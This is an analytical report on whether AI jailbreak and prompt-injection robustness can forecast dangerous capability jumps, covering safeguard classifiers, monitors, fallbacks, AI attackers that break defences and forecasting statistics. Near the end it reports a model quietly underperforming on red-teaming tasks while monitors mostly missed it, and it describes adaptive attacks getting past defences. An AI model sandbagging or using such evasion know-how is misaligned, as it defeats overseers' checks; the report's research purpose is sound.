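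Gray Swan also discovered that some runs that earlier cards listed as "without thinking" had used extended reasoning. For September, the fixed benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic stopped reporting some older models because some of the attacks were designed against those models. The September results were also the first to include *fallbacks*, in which a safeguard passes a request to an older model.

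Because of fallbacks, the official robustness score for the newest model, Fable 5.1, partly measured an older one. In the coding part of the fixed benchmark, about half of Fable 5.1's runs went to Claude Opus 4.8. This didn't distort the result much, since success rates were almost the same, at 0.06% for Opus 4.8 and 0.07% for Fable 5.1.

The series are also very short. There are only two directly comparable measurements of how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, 10 minutes for one model and 7 hours for a later one, and two points can't establish a trend. If that 42-fold rise repeated every six months, a model released a year after the second would take more than 12,000 hours to break.

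Fable 5 doesn't provide a comparable third data point. Before its launch, participants in a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting weaknesses, spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If such discoveries happened at random at a constant average rate, this would suggest that each takes at least 330 hours on average. But the participants were not AISI's experts, who made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

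With one clear jump in cyber ability and so few comparable robustness scores, nobody can estimate the regression from the start of this report.

### One model, two levels of robustness

Even a long series could mislead, because companies choose which weaknesses to work on. Davies describes a model that AISI took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests, a roughly 30-fold difference with no change in the model's general ability. Jailbreak times also varied across recent models from different companies, from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

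AISI again puts most of the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours down to effort and investment. It followed a period in which several companies added safety training, monitoring and faster repairs for known jailbreaks. We can learn a lot from the rise about what companies were protecting, but very little about how their models learned.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 allow an even cleaner comparison because they have identical weights. In Fable, a detector checks the model's internal activity for signs of hacking and sends suspicious exchanges to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block them. When an exchange is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers instead on most of Anthropic's services. As a result, Fable is about as useful for hacking as Opus 4.8. Mythos, which runs without these safeguards, built a working attack in 98% of the Firefox trials.

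Safeguards can also change after release. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, but the US government imposed export controls after someone reported a jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended access. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the model returned by 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This improved the system's robustness to that technique, but paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, notes that the model's weights were the same.

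This kind of protection can reduce ordinary performance, much as adversarial training did for image classifiers. Paddo points out that in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The safeguards had interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking.

Tests without the added safeguards give a better view of the trained model. In these, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests, compared with 90.7% for Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate of the models in its card, though it matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 at hacking. The tests used plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks, so they measure how readily models refuse more than how well they resist attack. Still, they show no sign that the models became more robust as they became more dangerous.

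### Do safeguards reveal what companies expect?

System-level robustness may still be evidence of what companies expect. Developers see their models before anyone else does, and strong safeguards cost money and annoy customers. If a company strengthens its safeguards when it expects to cross a dangerous threshold, outsiders can infer something about its private forecast.

Stronger safeguards are better evidence of a coming jump in capability when companies rarely strengthen them for other reasons. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a dangerous jump in the next six months, and companies strengthen their safeguards before 80% of jumps. If they also do so in 20% of the six-month periods without a jump, an observer who sees stronger safeguards can raise the estimated chance of a jump from 30% to 63%. If they do so in 60% of those periods, the estimate rises only to 36%.

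Anthropic's decision in May 2025 is the best case for robustness as an early warning. When it released Claude Opus 4, the company activated stronger protections called AI Safety Level 3. It could no longer rule out that the model crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons, though it had not established that the model did. By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help such people make a known chemical or biological weapon. The stronger protections may therefore have come as much as 16 months before a firm judgement that a model could give this kind of help.

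However, capability tests had shown the trend earlier. AISI's testers saw a model beat human experts at solving laboratory problems in mid-2024, and found late that year that models could write workable laboratory protocols. A government with access to those results had less to learn from Anthropic's decision. The public may have learned more from it, because AISI published its first overall analysis only in December 2025.

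In April 2026, by contrast, the dangerous ability came before the safeguards. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, through Project Glasswing, because it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release. Those safeguards were ready about two months later, in June. Anyone tracking the safeguards could have predicted when the public would get such a model, but would have had no warning that the model was coming.

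Anthropic also made September's changes in response to abilities it had already measured. It chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's increased cyber capabilities, and gave a similar reason for Opus 5.5. These decisions show that the company took its results seriously, but it published both in the same documents as the results.

Biology gives a better test of whether developers strengthen safeguards before models become more dangerous. In June, Anthropic began sending most of Fable 5's biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, because it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons-related requests was enough. In September, Mythos 5.1 fell short of Anthropic's next threshold, which covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

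Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. But in one exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. If a model crosses the threshold soon, June's broad restrictions will look like an early warning, but for now they may simply be cautious.

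Companies can also fail to raise an alarm when outsiders think they should. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, and Mowshowitz disagreed. Safeguards for customers would be a poor guide to the danger of automated research, because a company's own researchers can use the model without them.

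Developers also strengthen safeguards for reasons that have little to do with a coming jump. The July classifier was a response to a jailbreak and the government's reaction to it. Another of Fable 5's classifiers is meant to stop competitors from copying the model's abilities. Anthropic changed its safeguards in June, July and September, so the 36% figure in the example is probably closer to this signal's value than the 63%.

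A company's safeguards give even less protection, and less warning, once similar abilities reach open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. The capability of closed models is then a more useful indicator than robustness. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short cyber tasks and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated attacks. That is a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If the lag held, a government that saw Mythos Preview's results in April 2026 could expect an open-weight model with similar skills between August and November.

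## AI systems as attackers: measuring offence instead of defence

A company can raise a robustness score by adding a filter, so the score may be a poor measure of the model itself. Forecasters could instead measure how well a model finds weaknesses in other AI systems. This skill is closer to the abilities they worry about, because finding a flaw in a published defence is research that machine-learning experts do for a living.

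An AI system's skill at attacking is also easy to check. If the system produces images meant to fool a protected classifier, a program can run the classifier on them and count the mistakes. A successful attack shows that the attacker has the skill, whereas a model may pass a robustness test only because the attacker it faced was weak.

### Breaking published defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 75 defences against adversarial images. Of these, 51 are research code from 46 papers. To find them, the researchers narrowed about 612,000 papers to 211 with suitable defences and public code, then tried to run the code, but most of it no longer worked. The other 24 come from a Google self-study course and are known defences rewritten to be easy to analyse.

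For each defence, an AI agent can use the paper, the source code and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of the images, keeping the changes within a limit, which for CIFAR-10 is again 8/255. It may use any method and make any number of attempts. In the headline results, a defence counts as broken if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its accuracy on the unaltered images.

Coding agents built for other benchmarks broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that works through the stages a human expert would follow, and ran it with several models. They published the first two rows below in March 2025 and the last two in July:

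| Attacker | Textbook-style defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Models' performance on textbook exercises poorly predicted their performance in real attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defences.

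Some of the difficulty with research code has little to do with security. In the March tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences that use the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions missing from that version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the other 35, or 31%. A future model could therefore score much higher just by handling old software better.

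Breaking one defence is also less than a full research result, since published attack papers usually identify a new kind of failure and use it to break eight or more defences at once.

### Slower growth than on coding tests, then no data

Opus 4 came out less than a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To compare the improvement between them with progress on other benchmarks, it helps to use the odds of success, because a gain of ten points means more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Carlini and colleagues give figures for SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, and for the science questions in GPQA. Each rise took about a year or less:

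| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAdvExBench, research defences | 13% | 30% | 2.9 |
| GPQA | 39% | 77% | 5.2 |
| SWE-bench | 4% | 55% | 29 |

Attack skill grew much more slowly than coding skill. But with only 51 defences in the sample, attack skill could have grown by a factor of anywhere from about 1 to 8, so the difference between its growth and that on GPQA may be due to chance.

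The comparison stops in 2025 because nobody seems to have published AutoAdvExBench scores for 2026 models. The public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, ends with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Scores on general benchmarks kept rising. BestHub's *Claude Mythos Preview Crushes Benchmarks and Reveals 27‑Year‑Old Zero‑Day* reports scores on a checked subset of SWE-bench of 80.8% for Opus 4.6 and 93.9% for Mythos Preview. The odds of solving a task therefore rose by a factor of 3.7 in about two months. Without AutoAdvExBench scores from late 2025 and early 2026, nobody can say whether they rose before that jump, which would have given a warning, at the same time or not at all.

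Other work suggests that 2026 models would score far higher. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents received more than 30 published methods for attacking language models and a program to score new ones. The agents designed methods that beat all the published ones, including against a model trained to resist prompt injection. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning existing ideas, and the agents did much worse without the published methods. This partly supports Tsvi's doubt that language models can originate ideas, but recombination was enough to improve on experts' work.

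### The gap between attacker and target

Attack skill also matters to forecasters because every robustness score depends on it. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured this dependence by having 22 language models try to jailbreak 29 others, in more than 600 pairings. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that refusals to take part would not be mistaken for a lack of skill. Each attacker used up to four methods modelled on those of human testers, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. For each pair, the researchers kept only the best method's success rate.

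They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, the capability gap is

g = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(t / (1 − t))

and the typical curve for the attack success rate ρ is

log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = 1.73g − 0.79

When attacker and target are equally capable, the capability gap g is zero and the attack succeeds on 31% of requests. The success rate rises along an S-shaped curve as the attacker's relative capability increases, and falls as it decreases. A curve fitted only to targets from the Qwen2.5 family predicted the results for leading closed models fairly well.

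This is the best evidence so far for the by-product version of the claim. With four outliers excluded, the target's capability explained 83% of the variation in the highest attack success rate against it, compared with about 10% in the prompt-injection competition. The difference may arise partly because Panfilov and colleagues included models ranging from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to OpenAI's o3, while the competition compared only leading models.

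Four early Llama models are outliers, much harder to jailbreak than their exam scores predict. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the models' safety training is the reason. In the Llama 2 models, this training also led to refusals of harmless requests. Deliberate effort can therefore move a model far from the curve. The curve also uses exam scores as a proxy for both attack and defence, and a weak model trained specifically to attack might do far better than its exam score suggests.

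### One world, three trends

Suppose a company releases a model with an MMLU-Pro score of 50% and never changes it. The best AI attacker also scores 50% that year and improves by ten points a year. Each year another company releases a new model that is exactly as capable as the best attacker. A human tester, meanwhile, stays as skilled as an attacker that scores 50%. The curve gives these success rates:

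| Year | Best attacker's score | Best attacker against the unchanged model | Best attacker against the newest model | Human tester against the newest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 60% | 48% | 31% | 18% |
| 3 | 70% | 66% | 31% | 9% |
| 4 | 80% | 83% | 31% | 4% |
| 5 | 90% | 95% | 31% | 1% |

The unchanged model goes from fairly robust to almost defenceless, although nothing in it has changed. The newest models seem to make no progress against the best attacker, but very fast progress against the human tester. (The later rows are extrapolations, since the strongest attacker in the study scored only about 62%.)

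Robustness therefore depends on both the model and the attacker, so the success rate can stay flat while both become much more capable. If R is 31% every year, it can't predict anything in the regression from the start of this report.

Tests of real agents show a similar effect. *SIR* (2026) compared a fixed, handmade prompt injection with an AI attacker that improves its own attacks, using agents that operate a computer:

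| Target | Fixed attack | Self-improving attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 28% |

Against the fixed attack, Gemini 3.5 Flash looks perfectly robust. Against the self-improving one, it was slightly easier to attack than Opus 4.8.

A falling success rate for human testers may be especially misleading. Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human attacker is equivalent to a model that scores 89.8%. On their curve, such a person would succeed on 31% of requests against an equally capable model, but only 11% against one that scores 95%. They expect human testing to become less effective as models improve.

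AI may already be overtaking people at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic announced an automated attacker called Anvil in November 2026. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) reports that people in one bug bounty spent a total of 430 hours over more than seven weeks testing a filter for biological misuse, and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight test questions. Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biosecurity set-ups and matched them in the other. Some searches that had taken people weeks took Anvil hours. AISI's measure, the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, could therefore keep rising while the same safeguards become easier for AI attackers to break.

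### Limits of a single gap

Testing every attacker against every target could separate gains in attack from gains in defence, as chess ratings separate a player's strength from that of their opponents. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) did this on a small scale in *Adaptive Adversaries*. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked and defended in 21 scenarios, with 945 contests in total. The attackers won 11.4% of them. Overall, attacks succeeded least often against Opus (7.9%) and most often against Gemini (16.8%).

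But the order depended heavily on the scenario. In a follow-up with Opus as the attacker, defenders had to protect a secret in one scenario and resist pressure to accept a paper in another. As a defender, Opus lost 38 of 60 contests over the secret and none over the paper, while Gemini lost 12 over the secret and 47 over the paper. Chess ratings work because strong players tend to beat weak ones in most positions. These models show no such general strength in defence, which is further evidence against the single underlying ability that the common-difficulty version requires.

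Some defences may not depend much on the attacker's skill. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection, five of which had almost completely stopped a static attack. An adaptive attack got through four of those five. Most of the defences that held up best protect the system around the model. If software prevents an agent from sending email outside the company, a more persuasive attacker still can't get the agent to do it.

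### Does attack skill come before the danger?

An AI system that can break other systems' defences without help already has a dangerous ability, so a test of attack skill may detect the danger only once it exists. This is roughly what happened with Mythos Preview. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks as a "step-change" over earlier models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found a big jump.

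Carlini and colleagues argue that image classifiers are simple targets, so a model should be able to break them before it can exploit more advanced AI systems. For that reason, they hope AutoAdvExBench can serve as an "early indicator".

The order they expect is plausible for attacks that require research, but jailbreaks don't always require it. Panfilov and colleagues used open models such as Vicuna and Qwen2.5 to jailbreak other language models through conversation, at a time when the best models still failed to break most image defences. An attacker's average success correlated more strongly with its scores on social-science questions than with its scores on science and engineering questions, perhaps because persuasion matters more than technical skill.

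AutoAdvExBench records partial progress, which an early-warning measure needs to do. With no attack, the protected classifiers in the benchmark were 85.8% accurate on average. On the research defences, attacks by GPT-4o lowered average accuracy to 72.7%, those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 67.2%, and those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.5%. Someone following this average could see attackers improve before they broke many more defences.

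Attack skill may still add little to what forecasters know from capability tests. In Panfilov and colleagues' data, attackers' average success correlated at above 0.84 with MMLU-Pro scores. A correlation of 0.84 would make estimates of what attack skill adds to a forecast about 1.8 times as uncertain as they would be with no correlation. AutoAdvExBench could be more independent of capability tests, since OpenAI's reasoning models did worse on it than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Carlini and colleagues note that these models need differently designed agents, so their low scores may not reflect a lack of skill.

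Progress in attack may give warning of progress in robustness, even if it doesn't give warning of dangerous capabilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI used GPT-Red, an in-house AI attacker, to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection, and considered it too effective to release. The attacker had to become good before OpenAI could use it to improve the defence, so outsiders see the improvement in robustness without having been able to test the attacker behind it.

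Even AI companies may not know how skilled their models are at attack. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found the model had quietly underperformed on tasks such as testing other models for weaknesses, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this. A high attack score is therefore much stronger evidence that a model is skilled than a low score is that it isn't.

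## Which robustness measures a forecaster should track

The eight cases include ten measures a forecaster could track. No study has shown that any of them changes before dangerous abilities jump. Some have failed at least one of the four tests for a leading indicator. Others remain candidates only because nobody has measured them often enough to know whether they pass. In the tables, the "bare" model is the trained model without filters or monitoring.

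| Measure | Changes before jumps? | Adds to a capabilities score? | Few false alarms? | Reason for a link? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under pixel attacks | No, it lagged in 2022 | No sign of it | No, a reported advance in 2024 collapsed | Weak |
| Static adversarial datasets | No, they rise with ability | No | No | They test ability |
| Expert hours to a jailbreak | Once, on two data points | Unknown | No, spending raises them | Companies may foresee danger |
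| Prompt-injection success after many attempts | No, it fell in the same model that jumped | Possibly | No, new tests shift it | Weak |
| Compute to break the bare model | Untested | Partly reflects model size | Unknown | Moderate |
| Offence-defence slope | Untested | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |
| Resistance to unfamiliar attacks | Untested | Possibly | Probably | Strong, if one ability underlies both |
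| Examples needed per gain in robustness | Untested | Partly reflects model size | Unknown | Strong, if one ability underlies both |
| Reward-hacking rate | No, abilities rose while it persisted | Possibly | Unknown | Strong for hard-to-check tasks |
| AI attack skill | No data for the 2026 jump | Little for jailbreaks, perhaps more for research attacks | Probably | Strong, the skill is itself dangerous |

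Several of these measures have no regular publisher, and all of them can move for reasons that have nothing to do with a coming jump:

| Measure | What it would reveal | Main confounder | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under pixel attacks | Progress on one narrow defence | Small, specialised models | RobustBench |
| Static adversarial datasets | Whether models have outgrown old traps | General ability | Academic groups |
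| Expert hours to a jailbreak | Strength of a product's safeguards | Company effort, choice of topic | AISI |
| Prompt-injection success | Safety of agents that read untrusted text | Filters, reasoning effort, changed tests | Anthropic, Gray Swan |
| Compute to break the bare model | The attacker's real effort | Cost of running a bigger model | One-off studies |
| Offence-defence slope | Who gains when both sides spend more | Choice of attack | One-off studies |
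| Resistance to unfamiliar attacks | Whether a model learned the intended rule | Undisclosed training on similar attacks | Nobody regularly |
| Examples needed | How quickly a model learns a defence | Model size | One-off studies |
| Reward-hacking rate | Whether graders can steer training | Loopholes in particular tests, missed cases | AISI, some developers |
| AI attack skill | Ability to do security research | Old software, hidden ability | AutoAdvExBench, until 2025 |

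### A short list

Static datasets are the easiest to discard because they test capability rather than robustness. Accuracy against pixel-level attacks is only slightly more useful, since the best score barely improved while language models learned to solve competition mathematics. The offence-defence slope is useful for planning a security budget, but it could improve without any change in a model's capabilities.

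Expert hours and prompt-injection rates are better suited to forecasting misuse than capability, because both mostly reflect how hard a company has worked on a particular weakness. They are still tempting to use because they have official publishers and recent data.

The compute needed to break a bare model puts very different attacks on one scale, as the "work factor" does in traditional computer security. But Ehghaghi and colleagues found that this figure varied about fivefold between categories of harm within a single model, so a change in the mix of harmful requests tested could be mistaken for a gain in robustness.

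For capability, a forecaster should track resistance to unfamiliar attacks, the number of examples a model needs to learn a defence, and AI attack skill. Attack skill may give little advance warning, but it is at least close to the danger itself. Reward-hacking rates would belong on the list if someone measured them on work that people can't easily check. AISI's figures come from hacking tasks with an exact answer, where fragile graders were never the main obstacle.

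### The most diagnostic sign

Under the common-difficulty version of the claim, robustness and self-directed learning need the same missing ability. A model that acquires it should become resistant to many attacks at once, without training on them, and should also learn new tasks from few examples. Companies can't easily produce both results by spending more on safety.

The language classifiers that learned to ignore gibberish at the end of a prompt, but not at the beginning, lacked the ability to generalize from a few examples of an attack to other attacks. A model with this ability would ignore gibberish anywhere in a prompt after seeing a handful of cases. It would also do better against hidden instructions and altered images, even though its developers had not worked on those attacks.

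A forecaster should track several kinds of attack, because robustness to any one kind often improves by itself. If each of five kinds had an independent 30% chance of becoming much less effective from one generation of models to the next, all five would do so together about once in 400 generations. In practice the chances aren't independent, since a company may work on all five at once. So the improvement counts as a warning only if it appears without targeted training and comes with better learning from few examples, which would be an ordinary capability gain on its own.

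Even this sign might come too late, since the strict form of the common-difficulty version implies no lead time. The sign would give useful warning only if developers then needed months to turn better learning into dangerous abilities, or if they tested models long before releasing them.

### A test protocol

Nobody can look for this sign in the published record, because attackers, budgets and safeguards change from one test to the next. A suitable protocol would hold them fixed:

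1. Test the bare model, with no filters, no monitors and no fallback to another model, at the same reasoning limit each time.
2. Keep a frozen copy of one AI attacker and use it against every generation.
3. Give the attacker the same budget for every task, say 200 attempts and a set number of computing operations.
4. Choose tasks with a checkable right answer, such as keeping a password secret, and count only those the model gets right when nobody is attacking.
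5. Include kinds of attack that the testers invented after the model's training ended, and keep them secret.
6. Show the model 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 corrected examples of a new attack, and record how many it needs to halve the attacker's success rate.
7. Retest older models in every round, and date each result by when the model finished training.

The budget should count only the attacker's own compute, so that a bigger model doesn't look more robust just because it takes more compute to run. The fourth step prevents a weak model from passing only because it is incompetent.

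Newer models may resist a frozen attacker better just because they are more capable, so testers should also run a second series with the best current attacker against every generation. If newer models resist both attackers better than older ones do, the improvement is in the models. General ability could still explain that improvement, so the regression must also include the capabilities score.

The test needs to be fairly large. With 100 tasks for each kind of attack, a fall in the success rate from 20% to 15% is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is 5.4 percentage points. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error shrinks to 1.7 points, and the same fall is about three times the standard error.

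FAR.AI built something close to this measure for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombined them automatically, and tested four leading models under identical conditions with several hundred thousand prompts. It also kept some attacks secret. But it left the developers' filters on, so it tested products rather than bare models, and it has published only one round. Outsiders can already run the test on bare open-weight models, but they would need the developers' cooperation to do the same with closed models.

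### How far a signal should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a dangerous jump in the next six months at 10%, and then a robustness measure improves. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(jump | signal) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

where p is the initial probability, a is the share of pre-jump periods in which the signal appears, and b is the share of other periods in which it appears. The ratio a/b, called the likelihood ratio, determines how far the signal should raise the forecast. All the numbers here are illustrative:

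| Signal before jumps (a) | Signal at other times (b) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a jump if the signal appears | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 12% | 8% |
| 40% | 10% | 4 | 31% | 7% |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% | 3% |

The weak signal in the first row moves the forecast by about two percentage points, which is less than most forecasters' uncertainty about the initial 10%. Most of the robustness measures in the tables are probably this weak, because companies improve them in ordinary periods too. Even a likelihood ratio of 4 leaves a 69% chance that no jump follows.

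Robustness measures are far from independent, because one new filter can improve several of them at once. A forecaster who counted each improvement separately would become much too confident. If eight weak signals each had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, treating them as independent would give a combined ratio of 1.2⁸, or about 4.3, which is slightly stronger than one signal with a ratio of 4.

The true likelihood ratios are also unknown. If a signal had appeared before three of five past jumps, the 95% confidence interval for how often it precedes jumps would be about 15% to 95%. If it also appeared in 50% of ordinary periods, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.9, so the signal might be a reason to lower the forecast probability of a jump.

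### What forecasters already use

Direct measures of capability don't need a theory that links them to robustness. METR publishes one of the best known, the *time horizon*, a task-length estimate like AISI's for hacking but based on a wider range of software tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR runs each agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified form, the agent's chance of success is

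P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the human expert's time, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and s describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and s is 1, the agent completes 80% of two-hour tasks, so its "80% time horizon" is two hours. METR also checks for reward hacking and corrects the scores of runs in which it finds any.

The measure is nearing its upper limit. METR warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and that METR estimated how long the rest take.

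Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, as the capabilities score in *Safetywashing* did. Dangerous-capability tests, such as AISI's simulated network attacks, measure dangerous abilities more directly. Some forecasters also track *uplift*, which is how much AI speeds up people's work. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gives coding uplift more weight than time horizons or revenue in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), partly because it is clearer what level of uplift would correspond to fully automated coding.

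Forecasts of these measures have a mixed record. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the best AI scores at the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
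| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were better than those in the 2021 contest, but many participants had a recent result to help them. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows that about two-thirds of them answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had already raised the FrontierMath record to 24%.

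The same forecasters did worse on questions about dangerous capabilities. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average squared error of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge forecasters by, but these are the ones most directly related to a dangerous capability jump.

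In 2026, forecasters underestimated the time horizon too. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3.1 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, made a time-horizon forecast in mid-January that already looked clearly too low by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

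Other forecasters have overestimated the pace of AI progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the group's scenario.

Forecasters could use a better indicator, but tracking robustness seems unlikely to have prevented the errors they explained. On Cybench, Epoch AI thinks some participants failed to extrapolate the existing trend, while others expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores. On weapons, participants underestimated how much a model could help people without expertise. Better capability tests address these mistakes more directly than a jailbreak score does.

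### Does anyone forecast robustness?

A few people forecast robustness, mostly in small markets. The Metaculus question *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* concerns attackers who can do more than make small changes to pixels. In an old copy of the question, 77 forecasters had a median date of August 2026, and the middle half of their forecast ran from July 2024 to July 2029. They gave about a one-in-six chance that this wouldn't happen until after 2030.

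The most relevant question comes from Carlini, who published a set of about 30 in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) and offered participants yearly reminders of their answers until 2030. One asks when a leading open-weight model will reliably withstand jailbreaks and prompt injection, roughly as well as Linux or the Chrome browser withstands attacks today. Since an open-weight model can't rely on external filters, this is close to a question about model-level robustness. On Manifold's *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, a play-money market, traders in September 2025 gave these chances:

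| By 1 January | Chance |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 22% |
| 2027 | 51% |
| 2028 | 57% |
| 2030 | 83% |

Only seven people had traded, so the figures are weak evidence of informed opinion. The 51% looks much too high, given that AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, including products with far more protection than an open-weight model.

Specialists seem less optimistic. For *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski (2025) asked roughly 20 security researchers what they expected the worst outcome of prompt injection to be that year. Most named malicious code or stolen data, and Jagielski remembered only one who mentioned defences. Jagielski read this as an implicit prediction that nobody would solve the problem in 2025.

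Larger surveys mostly cover topics other than robustness. The AI Futures Project's 2026 survey covers benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's reports on its April and May surveys cover timelines, catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions, and their main findings include no forecast of robustness. By contrast, Manifold's market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gives a numerical forecast for general capability. In March 2026, traders thought a score between 170 and 175 was most likely, at 29%.

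A prediction platform could ask forecasters to predict next year's results on a fixed robustness test. They could then check whether knowing those results improved their capability forecasts.

### Forecasting misuse and release

Robustness is more useful for predicting whether people will be able to misuse an ability once a model has it. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic that kills 100,000. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and fell to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted safeguards.

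By these estimates, the safeguards would together remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* lists protection against jailbreaks, a requirement to keep the weights of leading models private, and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. Because the estimates cover the whole package, they don't show how much of the benefit comes from robustness. The study also shows why a capability forecast isn't enough for planning. The median respondent expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but models had already done so when the researchers checked.

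Tests of misuse risk should include filters and monitoring, because a real attacker has to get past them. On its leaderboard, FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 for all domains and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

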